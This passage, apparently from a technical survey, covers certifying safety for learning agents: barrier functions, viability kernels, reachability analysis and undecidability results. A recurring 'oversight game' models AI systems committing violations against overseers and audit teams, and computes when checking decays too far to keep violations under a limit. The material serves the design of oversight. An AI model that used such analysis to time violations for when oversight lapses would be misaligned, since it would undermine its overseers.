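which is the barrier condition for h = −g. For example, let f = (ψ−3)² + (θ−1)² with the constraint ψ ≤ 1. At ψ = 0.5, θ = 0, gradient descent proposes the direction (5, 2). With α = 1, ψ may rise at a rate of at most 0.5, so the filtered direction is (0.5, 2). The flow keeps reducing f and ends at (1, 1), the best permitted point.

Allibhoy and Cortés prove that the permitted set is invariant under the safe gradient flow, that f never increases along paths inside the set, and that the flow's equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. They contrast the flow with saddle-point methods, which adjust a penalty during learning and can leave the permitted set. The projected gradient stays inside the set but changes direction abruptly at the boundary. The safe gradient flow becomes the projected gradient as α goes to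 infinity.

The proof needs a constraint qualification: at every boundary point, some direction must lead away from all the active constraints at once. The earlier example of two discs touching at one point, where the boundary check failed, doesn't meet this condition. The flow is also continuous, and its guarantee doesn't always carry over to finite steps. With a straight constraint like ψ ≤ 1, a step of size γ stays inside if γα is at most 1, but when the constraint is curved, a step along the permitted direction can still cross the boundary.

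Interacting learners have no common function f. Each follows its own gradient, and a shared constraint makes the strategies open to one player depend on what the others do. An equilibrium under such a constraint is a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy within the shared constraint. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) designs learning dynamics that keep the shared constraint set invariant and whose resting point is exactly this equilibrium. The paper covers both the case where players see everyone's decisions and the case where they see only their neighbours'. It proves that the dynamics are asymptotically stable and checks the results in simulations. Allibhoy and Cortés extended the safe flow in 2025 to variational inequalities, a class of problems that includes many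 equilibrium problems, and *Safe Output-Regulation Flows for Constrained Optimization via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) continues this line of work.

In reinforcement learning, the learner also has to estimate both gradients from trial runs. Pol Mestres, Arnau Marzabal and Jorge Cortés adapted the safe flow to this case in 2025 under the name anytime safe reinforcement learning. They calculate how many trial runs per update are enough to keep a safe policy safe with a chosen probability. This probability covers only one update, and the risks add up over a long run, as they do with random payoffs. To bound the risk over a whole learning path, the designer has to make the failure probability allowed at update t shrink as t grows, for example in proportion to 1/t², which requires more trial runs.

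### Sharing a constraint among many agents

When many agents must satisfy a constraint together, a central program can solve one optimisation problem for all of them, but it is often more practical for each agent to take a share of the constraint. Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt developed this approach for robot swarms in a 2017 paper.

Take two robots that choose their own velocities v₁ and v₂ and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let d be the vector from the second robot to the first and h = |d|² − 1. Then dh/dt = 2d·(v₁ − v₂), and the barrier condition is

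2d·v₁ − 2d·v₂ ≥ −αh

If the first robot keeps 2d·v₁ ≥ −αh/2 and the second keeps −2d·v₂ ≥ −αh/2, the sum satisfies the condition. Each robot needs to know only the distance between them, not the other's intentions. At 2 metres apart with α = 1, h is 3 and each may approach at up to 0.375 metres per second.

The split can restrict robots more than safety requires. If the second robot stands still, the first could safely approach at 0.75 metres per second, but its share allows only 0.375. Wang and co-authors therefore gave robots with stronger brakes a larger part of the responsibility. The same division works for learning updates. If ten AI systems must keep their combined violation rate below a limit, each can take a tenth of the permitted rise.

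The number of pairs grows from 15 for six robots to 523,776 for 1,024, although a robot only has to consider other robots near enough to reach it. Ames and colleagues describe a trial on the Robotarium, a remotely accessible testbed, in which six ground robots monitored an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last. The robots' barriers covered collisions, two moving obstacles and the energy needed to return to a charging station.

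Designing h by hand is hard when agents have complicated dynamics. In 2021, Zengyi Qin and co-authors trained neural networks to produce the barrier function and control policy together, using an architecture that accepts any number of neighbours. They trained with 8 agents and ran the result with up to 1,024. Songyuan Zhang and co-authors published GCBF+ in 2024. It represents agents and obstacles as a graph in which each agent sees only its neighbours. A single barrier function on such graphs covers a group of any size if it satisfies the condition everywhere. In simulations with up to 256 agents, GCBF+ performed up to 20 per cent better than the best hand-designed barrier method, and with 1,024 agents it performed up to 40 per cent better than leading reinforcement learning methods. Zhang and co-authors also used it to fly a swarm of small drones.

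A 2025 successor from the same group, DGPPO, no longer needs a known model of the dynamics or a ready-made controller to correct. Its developers report that it matched the task performance of baselines that ignored safety and the safety rates of the most cautious baselines. These rates are measurements and can't replace a proof of safety. If 98 per cent of 1,024 agents avoid every collision, about 20 still crash.

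### Learning the invariant set along with the task

Most safe multi-agent reinforcement learning limits the expected total cost over a run, which permits occasional disasters. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require h ≥ 0 at every state that the agents visit. They consider cooperating agents with one shared reward. Some states satisfy h ≥ 0 although no joint policy can keep the agents safe from there on, so their method first looks for an invariant set. It assigns each state z a safety value under the current joint policy:

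V(z) = γ · min{h(z), V(next state)}

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the path from z stays safe for ever, V is zero, because the discounted margins shrink to nothing. If h falls to −0.2 at the third step after z and nowhere lower, V is −0.2γ⁴. The invariant set contains the states where V isn't negative.

Inside this set, the agents maximise reward using only actions that keep the next state in the set. Outside it, they minimise violations. They update one at a time, each taking the others' latest policies as given. This matters because two robots at a narrow door may each find it safe to go through as long as the other waits. If both updated at once, each assuming the other would wait, they would collide.

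Li and Azizan prove that this process reaches a generalised Nash equilibrium, at which no agent can do better alone without breaking the shared constraint, though several agents might do better by changing together. Suppose two robots are carrying a table towards a pillar, and the table falls unless both step aside at once. If their current policy is to walk straight on, neither can improve safety alone, and the method may class the state as unrecoverable even though a joint change would save them. This error makes the computed safe set too small, which reduces performance but not safety.

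The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and no randomness. For larger problems, Li and Azizan approximate the values with neural networks in their MADAC algorithm. They report much higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on standard safety benchmarks. Some violations remain, and one reason may be that distant violations barely change the value function. With γ = 0.9, a violation of size 0.2 that lies 50 steps ahead gives V = −0.0009, while a safe state has V = 0. A network error of 0.001 is enough to hide this difference. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the difference to 0.12 but makes the values slower to learn.

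### Where the filter has nothing left to choose

A filter can enforce the barrier condition only if at least one available action satisfies it. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) builds this requirement into the definition of a barrier-value function by taking the best action within fixed limits.

The lane-keeping problem of Ames and colleagues shows what happens otherwise. A car may drift up to 0.9 metres from the centre of its lane. Suppose it can change its sideways speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. If it is 0.4 metres from the limit and drifting outwards at 1 metre per second, it needs 0.5 metres to stop and will leave the lane whatever the filter does. Ames and colleagues therefore subtract the stopping distance from h:

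h = 0.9 − (offset towards the limit) − (sideways speed)²/(2 × greatest acceleration)

The filter then corrects the car while it still has room. In their cruise-control simulation, the plain barrier h = D − 1.8v, for a distance D and a speed v, kept the car safe but required acceleration and braking beyond comfortable limits. They replaced it with one that accounts for the permitted force. The oversight game has a similar problem when the audit team is too small to supply 25 per cent. Viability theory, the subject of the next section, identifies the states that such a team has to avoid from the start.

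Sometimes the designer's control doesn't directly affect dh/dt. Suppose there is no audit team, but the designer can pay the overseer a bonus for each check. The bonus changes how fast x rises, but dh/dt depends on x itself. Ames and colleagues handle such cases with a second barrier, which here requires the overseer's checking rate to stay above the values in the table's α = 1 column. A start at x = 0.05, y = 0.4 is then outside the certified set, because no bonus can raise x instantly. Even inside the set, the required bonus can be very large. At y = 0.3 and x = 0.012, keeping the second barrier takes a bonus of about 27 times the cost of a check, because an overseer who hardly ever checks learns very slowly that checking pays.

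Constraints can also conflict. If checks delay work and management caps them at 20 per cent of cases, the table's α = 1 column requires more checks than the cap allows once y passes 0.45, and the optimisation problem has no solution. When one constraint concerns performance, Ames and colleagues make it soft, so that the program can violate it with a penalty. A solution then always exists, and safety takes precedence. That works for the cap on checks, but not for a robot in a corridor with another robot closing in from each side, because both constraints concern collisions. The designer then has to prevent that state earlier, with a barrier that covers all three robots together. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists infeasible optimisation problems among the open problems for barrier methods in reinforcement learning,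 along with deadlock, in which filtered agents block one another and stop making progress.

A shared constraint works only if every agent keeps to its share. Suppose two robots are 2 metres apart and one ignores the scheme, approaching at 1 metre per second. The other can advance at 0.375 metres per second and stay within its share, but the distance then shrinks faster than the barrier condition allows. To satisfy the condition on its own, it would have to back away at 0.25 metres per second. At the minimum distance of 1 metre, it has to retreat as fast as the other robot advances, which a slower robot can't do. A designer who expects some agents to ignore the scheme has to make each agent responsible for the whole constraint, as the oversight example does by assuming nothing about how the overseer learns. When everyone cooperates, the agents then move more cautiously than they need to.

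If a learned barrier function h is wrong at some state, the filter protects the wrong set, and the error is easy to miss because the filter's optimisation problems still have solutions. Even on the Segway, the barrier function was a polynomial fitted to a safe set that Ames and colleagues had computed on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 states, so the proof covers the hardware only as far as the fit is accurate. The gap between proof and hardware is wider with neural networks, and Kushwaha and Biron note that certificates may lose validity under function approximation and when the data shift. Adapting learners cause such shifts themselves, because as their policies change they visit states that were rare in the training data, where the function's accuracy is unknown. The methods for checking neural Lyapunov functions also apply to barrier functions, but the check has to cover every state that the learners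 might reach later in training.

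## Viability and reachability: the states from which safety can still be kept

Suppose the audit team in the oversight game can cover at most 20 per cent of the cases the overseer leaves unchecked. The overseer learns by the replicator rule and currently checks 0.1 per cent of cases. The violation rate y is 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5. But even if the team audits as much as it can from now on, y will peak at about 0.52. The current state is outside the unsafe set, but the team can no longer keep y within the limit.

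The barrier filter from the previous section does not detect this. With α = 1, it requires 14.6 per cent total checking at y = 0.4, which the team can supply. Shortly after y passes 0.45, the team can no longer supply the checking the filter requires, but by then it is far too late to change the outcome.

### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one available control keeps the system safe forever. Unlike an invariant set, it requires only that some control can always keep the system inside. Jean-Pierre Aubin set out a theory built around the kernel in a 1991 book.

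The standard algorithm starts with every state outside the unsafe set and deletes doomed states in rounds:

K₀ = all safe-looking states
Kₙ₊₁ = the states in Kₙ from which some control leads to a state in Kₙ

The algorithm stops when a round deletes no states. For example, suppose a cart is rolling towards the edge of a platform. Its state is its distance d from the edge in metres and its speed v towards the edge, a whole number from −1 (backing away) to 3. In each step, the cart moves v metres, and then the driver changes the speed by at most 1. The cart falls off if d drops below zero.

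The first round deletes the states whose next move goes over the edge: speed 3 at up to 2 metres, speed 2 at up to 1 metre, and speed 1 at 0 metres. The second round deletes the states that can only lead to deleted ones: speed 2 at 2 metres and speed 3 at 3 or 4 metres. The third round deletes speed 3 at 5 metres, because the best the driver can do from there is reach speed 2 at 2 metres. The fourth round deletes nothing, so the remaining states are the kernel.

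Now a gust of wind can push the cart up to 1 metre further towards the edge in each step. A state stays in the set after a round only if, for every gust, some control leads to a state still in the set. The states that are never removed form the discriminating kernel, the version of the viability kernel for systems with an adversary.

| Speed | Smallest safe distance, no wind | Smallest safe distance, gusts |
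| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 3 m |
| 2 | 3 m | 6 m |
| 3 | 6 m | 10 m |

A cart that couldn't reverse would have no safe state on a finite platform if the wind never stopped. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* calls a set like this platform a repeller. Every path leaves a repeller within some maximum time, but an analyst can at least find the states from which a path can stay longest.

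In the discriminating kernel, the controller knows the current disturbance when it acts. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, mention a stricter variant, the leadership kernel, for controllers that must choose their action before knowing the disturbance. The difference matters when, for example, gusts from the left and right require opposite responses.

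A learner's adversary can be another learner. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) splits a linear system into two parts and treats one as a worst-case disturbance to the other. The resulting set lies inside the true kernel, so it is safe to use but may leave out states from which safety can still be kept. In the oversight game the set can shrink to almost nothing, because a worst-case overseer could stop checking, and a team capped at 20 per cent would then fail from every starting state that has any violations.

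### When the grid is too coarse

A computer handles a continuous state space by laying a grid over it, and the next state rarely falls exactly on a grid point. Patrick Saint-Pierre's 1994 algorithm therefore widens the set of next states until it contains a grid point. As the grid gets finer, the result converges to the true kernel. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) points out that it converges from outside, so at any given resolution it generally includes some states from which safety cannot be kept. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) identifies the same problem in grid methods generally and offers one that, at every resolution, may leave out safe states but does not include unsafe ones.

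An analyst can also estimate the viability kernel from inside. A viability domain is a set in which every state has a control that keeps the system in the set. According to *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), the kernel is the union of all viability domains, so any domain an analyst finds lies inside it and is safe to use.

Liniger and Lygeros get an inner estimate by treating the rounding error as an adversarial disturbance. If the true state is within r of a grid point, and the dynamics magnify distances by at most a factor L, then the next state is within L·r of the predicted one. They add a disturbance of that size and compute the discriminating kernel. If a grid point is in this kernel, safety can be kept from every state in its cell.

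They tried this on miniature race cars, about 10 by 5 cm, on a track 37 cm wide. The state consisted of position, heading and one of a list of constant-velocity manoeuvres. The car could stay on the track for ever from only about 35 per cent of the grid points on it. At the rest, the car was still on the track but going too fast or in the wrong direction to stay there.

With 65.5 million grid points, the ordinary kernel took about 5 hours to compute and the robust one about 44. With 157 million points, the times were 12 and 110 hours. Using a kernel left the planner fewer routes to consider while driving and cut its median planning time from 44 milliseconds to about 1. In simulations of 10,000 time steps, the car was off the track in 10 steps without a kernel, 0 and 3 steps with the ordinary kernels, and 1 and 6 steps with the robust ones. The guarantee covers a simplified model of the car,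 while the simulation used a more detailed one, which probably explains the remaining violations.

### A capped audit team

In the oversight game the kernel doesn't need a grid. When the team audits 20 per cent of unchecked cases, total checking is 0.2 + 0.8x, and the learning rules become

dx/dt = x(1−x)(5y − 1)
dy/dt = y(1−y)(0.2 − 3.2x)

The second line is zero at x = 0.0625, so under full audits the learners cycle round x = 0.0625, y = 0.2. The method that produced H in the section on Lyapunov functions now gives the conserved quantity

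J = x^0.2 (1−x)³ y(1−y)⁴

Suppose y is above 0.2 and x is below 0.0625. Both rates then rise whatever the team does, so safety depends on whether x reaches 0.0625 before y reaches 0.5. Full audits give the smallest rise in y for each rise in x, so if they can't keep the system safe, nothing else the team does can. The critical path reaches x = 0.0625 exactly when y is 0.5, where J is 0.0148. For any other y, the smallest safe x is the x that makes J equal 0.0148. At y = 0.4, y(1−y)⁴ is 0.0518, so x^0.2(1−x)³ must be at least 0.285, which gives x = 0.0019.

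The same calculation works for any cap A below 25 per cent, with 1 − 4A as the exponent of x in J.

| Violation rate y | Smallest safe checking rate, cap 20% | Cap 10% | No team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 6.25% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 0.45 | 0.7% | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

The numbers in the 20 per cent column are tiny because the overseer learns much faster than the AI system does under full audits. At y = 0.4, the odds of a check grow by a factor of e per unit of learning time, while the odds of a violation grow by a factor of at most e^0.2. Even an overseer who rarely checks usually catches up if the team starts early enough.

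The team also has to know when to stop auditing. From x = 0.7, y = 0.1, y later peaks at 0.63 without audits and at 0.74 if the team always audits at its cap. Constant auditing does worse here because auditing when violations are rare makes them rarer still, so the overseer finds even less and lets its own checks decline for longer. If the team audits at its cap only while y is above 0.2, the peak is 0.30. This rule is the best available from any start, because audits raise H while y is above 0.2 and lower it while y is below.

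The kernel also has an upper limit on checking. At y = 0.2, safety cannot be kept if the checking rate starts above about 94 per cent. From a start of 98 per cent, violations almost disappear, the checking rate falls to about 8 in a million, and y then climbs to 0.59 even though the team times its audits perfectly. This result depends on how slowly checking recovers under the replicator rule, so real overseers may behave differently.

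The left edge is sensitive to the payoffs. If the designer knows only that the AI system loses between 2 and 4 for a caught violation, the right set is the discriminating kernel, where an adversary chooses the loss. The smallest safe checking rate then rises from 0.2 to 2.1 per cent at y = 0.4, and from 6.25 to 16.7 per cent at y = 0.5. Finite learning steps need a further margin because each step lowers J slightly, as it does H.

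### Reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state the system can get to from given starting states under given uncertainty. If it doesn't touch the unsafe set, those starting states are safe over the time horizon the computation covers. A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system will be in the unsafe set at one particular time. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) distinguishes it from the backward reachable tube, which contains the states from which the system will be in the unsafe set at some time up to a horizon. If the tube is computed for the best control against the worst disturbance over an unlimited horizon, the states outside it are the ones from which safety can be kept.

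Forward sets need a fixed controller, so they can be used to verify one particular system but not to find the largest safe set. Their advantage is that they take less computation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that, for some shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. However, the program encloses the true set in a simple shape at every step, so error builds up along the way.

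Bounding the reachable set with upright boxes works badly when learning cycles. If a square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is √2 times as wide. After eight such turns, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start.

### The safety value

The kernel sorts states into safe and doomed. In 2005 Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin gave a formulation of reachability that also measures by how much, using the Hamilton–Jacobi equations of optimal control. Let h(z) be the safety margin, as in the previous section. The safety value V(z) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from z on, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes this as a zero-sum game between the two. In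 steps, it satisfies

V(z) = min{ h(z), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

The worst margin is either the present one or the worst one still to come. To compute V, a program sets V = h everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. For the cart without wind, the margin is the distance d. At speed 3 with 5 metres left, V goes from 5 to 2 to 0 and settles at −1, so the cart will overshoot by at least a metre. At the same speed with 10 metres left, V settles at 4.

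The states with V at or above zero form the largest safe set. V also defines a controller that picks the control leading to the highest V, which for the cart means braking. A safety filter can allow any driver action that leads to a state with V at or above zero, and brake otherwise.

In continuous time, with a value that has settled, the equation is

min{ h(z) − V(z), max over controls of min over disturbances of ∇V · f } = 0

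Here f is the speed and direction of motion. Either the present margin is the worst one, or the best control holds V constant. In the capped oversight game, h is 0.5 − y, and V is 0.5 minus the highest future violation rate. V is 0.13 at x = 1 per cent and y = 0.3, and −0.02 at the doomed start from the beginning of this section. An audit lowers y, so the controller audits at the cap wherever V falls as y rises, and not at all wherever V rises with y. The slope of V in y changes sign at y = 0.2, which gives the timing rule again.

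A filter based on V can wait a long time before intervening. From x = 1 per cent and y = 0.3, the team can wait until y reaches 0.486, when the overseer checks 2.2 per cent of cases. If the team then audits at its cap, y peaks at exactly 0.5. Auditing at the cap from the start would have kept the peak at 0.37. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) states the general rule that any control is allowed outside the tube, as long as the safety control takes over at its edge. Wang and colleagues warn that such switching can make a system jerk back and forth when its task keeps driving it towards the edge. Barrier functions correct more smoothly, but the safe sets they certify are often smaller.

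A value computed over a limited horizon guarantees safety only for that horizon. With a two-step horizon, the cart at 5 metres and speed 3 still has a value of 0 and counts as safe. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) gives two ways to extend the guarantee. One is to require that, before the horizon ends, the system reach a set it can stay in forever, such as standing still.

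The other is to let the horizon grow without limit. This needs a discount factor because the undiscounted recursion also has wrong solutions. For example, if h is never below −100, then V = −100 everywhere satisfies the recursion. A grid computation avoids this solution by starting from V = h, but a learning algorithm that starts from arbitrary guesses may not.

### Physical states and strategies

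In the multi-agent literature, the state in these calculations is nearly always physical. *Pareto optimal multi-robot motion planning* (2018) approximates a viability kernel for a group of robots on finer and finer grids of space and time. The calculation outputs the robots' plans, but the paper does not examine which plans the robots pass through before reaching the final ones.

*Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to learning, since it combines reachable sets with a potential game. Each vehicle plans a route, and a bound on the disturbances gives an ellipsoid around each planned position that must contain the vehicle's actual position. Both vehicles in a pair get the same penalty, e^(−λξ), where ξ is zero when their ellipsoids touch and grows as they separate. Because the penalty is shared, the game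 has a potential. The vehicles revise their plans one at a time, and only when a revision improves the vehicle's objective by at least a fixed amount, so they stop after finitely many revisions.

Mai and colleagues report no collisions in simulations with 3 to 15 quadrotors and four noise levels. In tests with small wheeled vehicles at a crossing, the smallest distance was 0.4 metres, above the 0.3-metre minimum. But other terms in the objective can outweigh the penalty if its weight λ is too low. Some simulated runs had collisions with λ at 1 or 5, and none did at 10 or 15, so the choice of λ rests on trials rather than a proof.

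The ellipsoids also contain positions and velocities, not strategies, so the vehicles can pass through colliding plans while they revise. This is harmless here because they drive only the final plan, but it would matter for learners that act while they learn.

Li and Azizan prove a guarantee that does cover the learning process, although their state is again that of the environment. Their agents pursue reward inside an invariant set of environment states, and this set never shrinks from one round of learning to the next. If the current joint policy keeps the agents safe from some starting state, every later joint policy does too. The joint policies that are safe from that state therefore form an invariant set of the learning process.

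The proof relies on agents updating one at a time, which also keeps the search small. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, but one round of individual updates compares only 50 at each state. In the deep-learning version, a weighted penalty replaces the hard restriction on actions, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

The oversight calculation applied the same tools to the strategies themselves, which requires no change to the mathematics. The calculation was easy because there were two strategies, each described by one number.

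### Learned values and how to check them

A grid over many dimensions has too many points to compute, so researchers train neural networks to represent V. DeepReach, developed by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation by penalising the size of any violation at randomly sampled states and times. This requires a formula for the dynamics. When only a simulator is available, reinforcement learning can use the discounted recursion to estimate V from trial runs. Wang and colleagues recommend grids for low-dimensional systems with known equations, DeepReach-style training for larger ones, and reinforcement learning for black-box systems.

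Interacting learners often fall in the last group, since their rewards come from experience. Conditions may also change after training, for example when an audit team loses staff. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* computes the reachable set in advance as a function of such quantities, much as the table above depends on the cap, so a running system can update its safe set without recomputing it.

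Where a learned V is close to zero, a small error can make a doomed state count as safe. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) therefore estimates an error margin for DeepReach's output and shrinks the safe set by that amount. A simple version accepts only states with V above some δ, draws states from this set at random and simulates the learned controller from each. If any run fails, δ goes up and the test starts again with fresh samples. If more than 0.1 per cent of the accepted states were doomed, the chance of 14,000 runs all staying safe would be below one in a million.

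The test treats the network as a black box, so the network's size doesn't matter, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. However, each simulation covers only a limited time, and the accepted set may still contain a few doomed states. If a system reaches states more or less at random, having 0.1 per cent of them doomed may be tolerable. But training moves a learner towards higher rewards, including any that happen to lie in the doomed 0.1 per cent, and the sampled test doesn't bound how often that happens.

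## The cost of certification as learners and parameters multiply

The joint state of the oversight game has two dimensions, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10⁴ points. Two learners with six actions each need ten dimensions, because each learner's six action probabilities add up to one, which leaves five free numbers. At the same resolution, the grid has 10²⁰ points. A computer that processes a billion points per second would need about 3,000 years for one pass, and the grid methods of the previous section make many passes.

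### Halvings and pieces

Certifying a trapping region requires checking only its boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the region. Suppose the region is an N-dimensional box with sides of length 1, and the inward speed is m everywhere on a face. The rigorous algorithm of Czechowski and Oliehoek repeatedly halves the face until every piece has a diameter below 2m/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant. This requires at least L/(2m) pieces along each of the face's N−1 directions, and so at least (L/(2m))^(N−1) pieces for the whole face.

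The running-time theorem in Czechowski and Oliehoek gives a far smaller number, with log(L/2m) in place of L/2m. The proof counts how often the algorithm halves each direction and multiplies these counts. But with L/2m = 64, as in the table, six halvings cut a line into 64 pieces, and the algorithm has to evaluate the learning rule on every one.

| Dimensions N | Grid of 100 points per dimension | Per face, counting halvings: 6^(N−1) | Per face, counting pieces: 64^(N−1) |
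| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 216 | 262,144 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column is the correct worst case, and it agrees with the paper's closing remarks, which describe the complexity as exponential. It can still be too low, because in ten dimensions the diagonal of a cubic piece is about three times its side, which can add a factor of about 3⁹, or 20,000.

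The algorithm often uses fewer pieces than the worst case because it cuts finely only where the inward speed is low. In the two-player game with fourth powers, at a = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, it used seven pieces per face, while the worst-case formula allows for 15.

The number of samples needed grows in the same way. The traffic check took 1,000 samples at about a minute of processor time each. Ten junctions with five sample points per direction would need 20 × 5⁹ samples, about 39 million. These would take roughly 70 processor-years, even if the larger network took no longer to simulate.

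### When learning can imitate a computer

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that for some games, no algorithm can always tell whether a replicator path will enter a given set, regardless of computing power. The paper constructs a game in which learning carries out computations.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of internal states and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever stop. The proof for learning paths has four steps. It matches "the machine stops" with "the learning path enters a certain set", so a program that could always decide whether a path enters such a set would also solve Turing's problem.

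1. Write the machine's situation as three whole numbers. One is the internal state, and the digits of the other two are the symbols on the tape. If the tape reads 3, 1, 4 and the machine is at the 1, the two numbers are 41 (the digits from the machine's position onwards, in reverse) and 3.
2. Find polynomial equations of motion whose path passes close to the numbers for each successive situation. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas had done this in 2021, building on earlier work. Their polynomials have degree 58, and the motion takes place on a 17-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in 18-dimensional space.
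3. Extend the motion to the whole space by adding xᵢ(1 − r²) to the speed of each coordinate xᵢ, where r is the distance from the centre. Then r² changes at the rate 2r²(1 − r²), so every path that doesn't start at the centre approaches the sphere. Andrade and colleagues also shift the sphere so that all coordinates stay positive.
4. Turn the polynomials into a game. A theorem that the same three researchers had proved in 2021 embeds any such motion in the replicator dynamics of a matrix game, without approximation.

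The last step uses about one action for each distinct product of powers in the polynomials. There are at most C(76,18) such products, so each player needs at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions. Andrade and colleagues expect that a much smaller game would be enough, but nobody has shown how small. The oversight game is certainly too small, because the conserved quantity H is enough to answer the question for every starting point.

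If a path enters an open unsafe set, an analyst can detect this in finite time by simulating the path with strict error bounds. But no sound method of finding proofs by computer can certify every safe path in the constructed game. If one could, a program could simulate a path and search for a safety proof at the same time, and one of the two would always finish. The program would then solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

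One-sided certificates, such as invariant sets and barrier functions, avoid this problem because they prove safety only for the starting points they cover and leave the rest undecided. Andrade and colleagues note that undecidability may not hold for a specific game or learning rule. Their construction also needs unlimited precision, because it has to fit an ever longer tape into a bounded region. Learners on a real computer have finitely many possible joint states, so following a deterministic path until it repeats would in principle show whether it is safe. But a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the path could be far too long to follow.

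Andrade and colleagues prove a weaker result for multiplicative weights, the stepwise version of the replicator rule. One step of size η deviates from the smooth path by at most 1 − e^(−2η), but later motion can magnify the deviation, and their bound on the total deviation grows exponentially with time. For any k, they can choose η small enough for the rule to imitate every machine whose outcome is determined within k steps. Running such a machine for k steps reveals whether it stops, so this result doesn't show that any question about multiplicative weights is undecidable. Whether the rule can imitate every machine remains open.

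### Games in which no rule settles at the equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that some games have no learning rule that always settles at a Nash equilibrium. A designer therefore can't always avoid these difficulties by choosing such a rule and checking only the equilibria. Their example, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens devised in 1986, has two players with three actions each. Its Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six sides in the four-dimensional space of strategies.

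The equilibria form a loop inside a strategy space that has no holes. If every path ended on the loop and play could keep returning only to equilibria, the motion would continuously contract the whole space onto the loop. That is impossible, just as no one can continuously shrink a disc onto its rim while the rim stays in place. So under any continuous rule, some starting points lead to cycles or to states that aren't equilibria, or the rule moves players away from some equilibrium.

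That last possibility weakens the result, because a rule that pulls all players towards one chosen equilibrium settles from every start but also moves players who are at the other equilibria and have no reason to change. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem with the requirement that equilibria stay fixed. The proof also covers only rules without randomness or memory.

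In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and for these games Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets both requirements. It moves the players straight towards one equilibrium, at a speed proportional to what they could still gain by switching strategies, so it stops at any equilibrium on the way. The designer has to compute the target equilibrium first, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

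They also prove an impossibility result for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the result holds for ε up to about 0.09, and it still holds after small changes to the payoffs. It applies only to rules whose long-run states are exactly the whole set of approximate equilibria, so it does not cover a rule that settles only at exact equilibria, even though those are also approximate equilibria.

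This does little to weaken path guarantees, because they don't need convergence. Milionis and colleagues leave open whether the loop attracts paths that start near it. If it does, a tube around the loop could be a trapping region.

Hakim and colleagues compute where play ends up instead. They draw a graph whose nodes are the combinations of pure actions, with an arrow wherever one player can switch actions without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. Finding these groups takes time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows fast with the number of players, and 30 players with two actions each already have 32 billion payoffs. In games on networks, where each payoff depends on a few neighbours and the description is short, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm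 avoids exponential time. In the oversight game, the only sink contains all four combinations, so it rules out nothing, like the earlier test of closure under better replies.

### Fewer numbers to track

Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that local interactions and symmetry among learners could reduce the dimension, but they don't test either idea. The oversight game illustrates how much symmetry can reduce it.

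Suppose 50 overseers check the work of 50 AI systems, and each case goes to a random overseer. Every AI system then faces the average checking rate x̄, and every overseer faces the average violation rate ȳ. Under the replicator rule, each AI system's log-odds of a violation change at the rate 1 − 4x̄, and each overseer's log-odds of a check change at the rate 5ȳ − 1. Because these rates are the same for everyone in a group, the differences between members' log-odds stay constant. Given the starting values, the overseers' shared shift in log-odds and the AI systems' shared shift are therefore enough to determine the whole 100-dimensional joint state.

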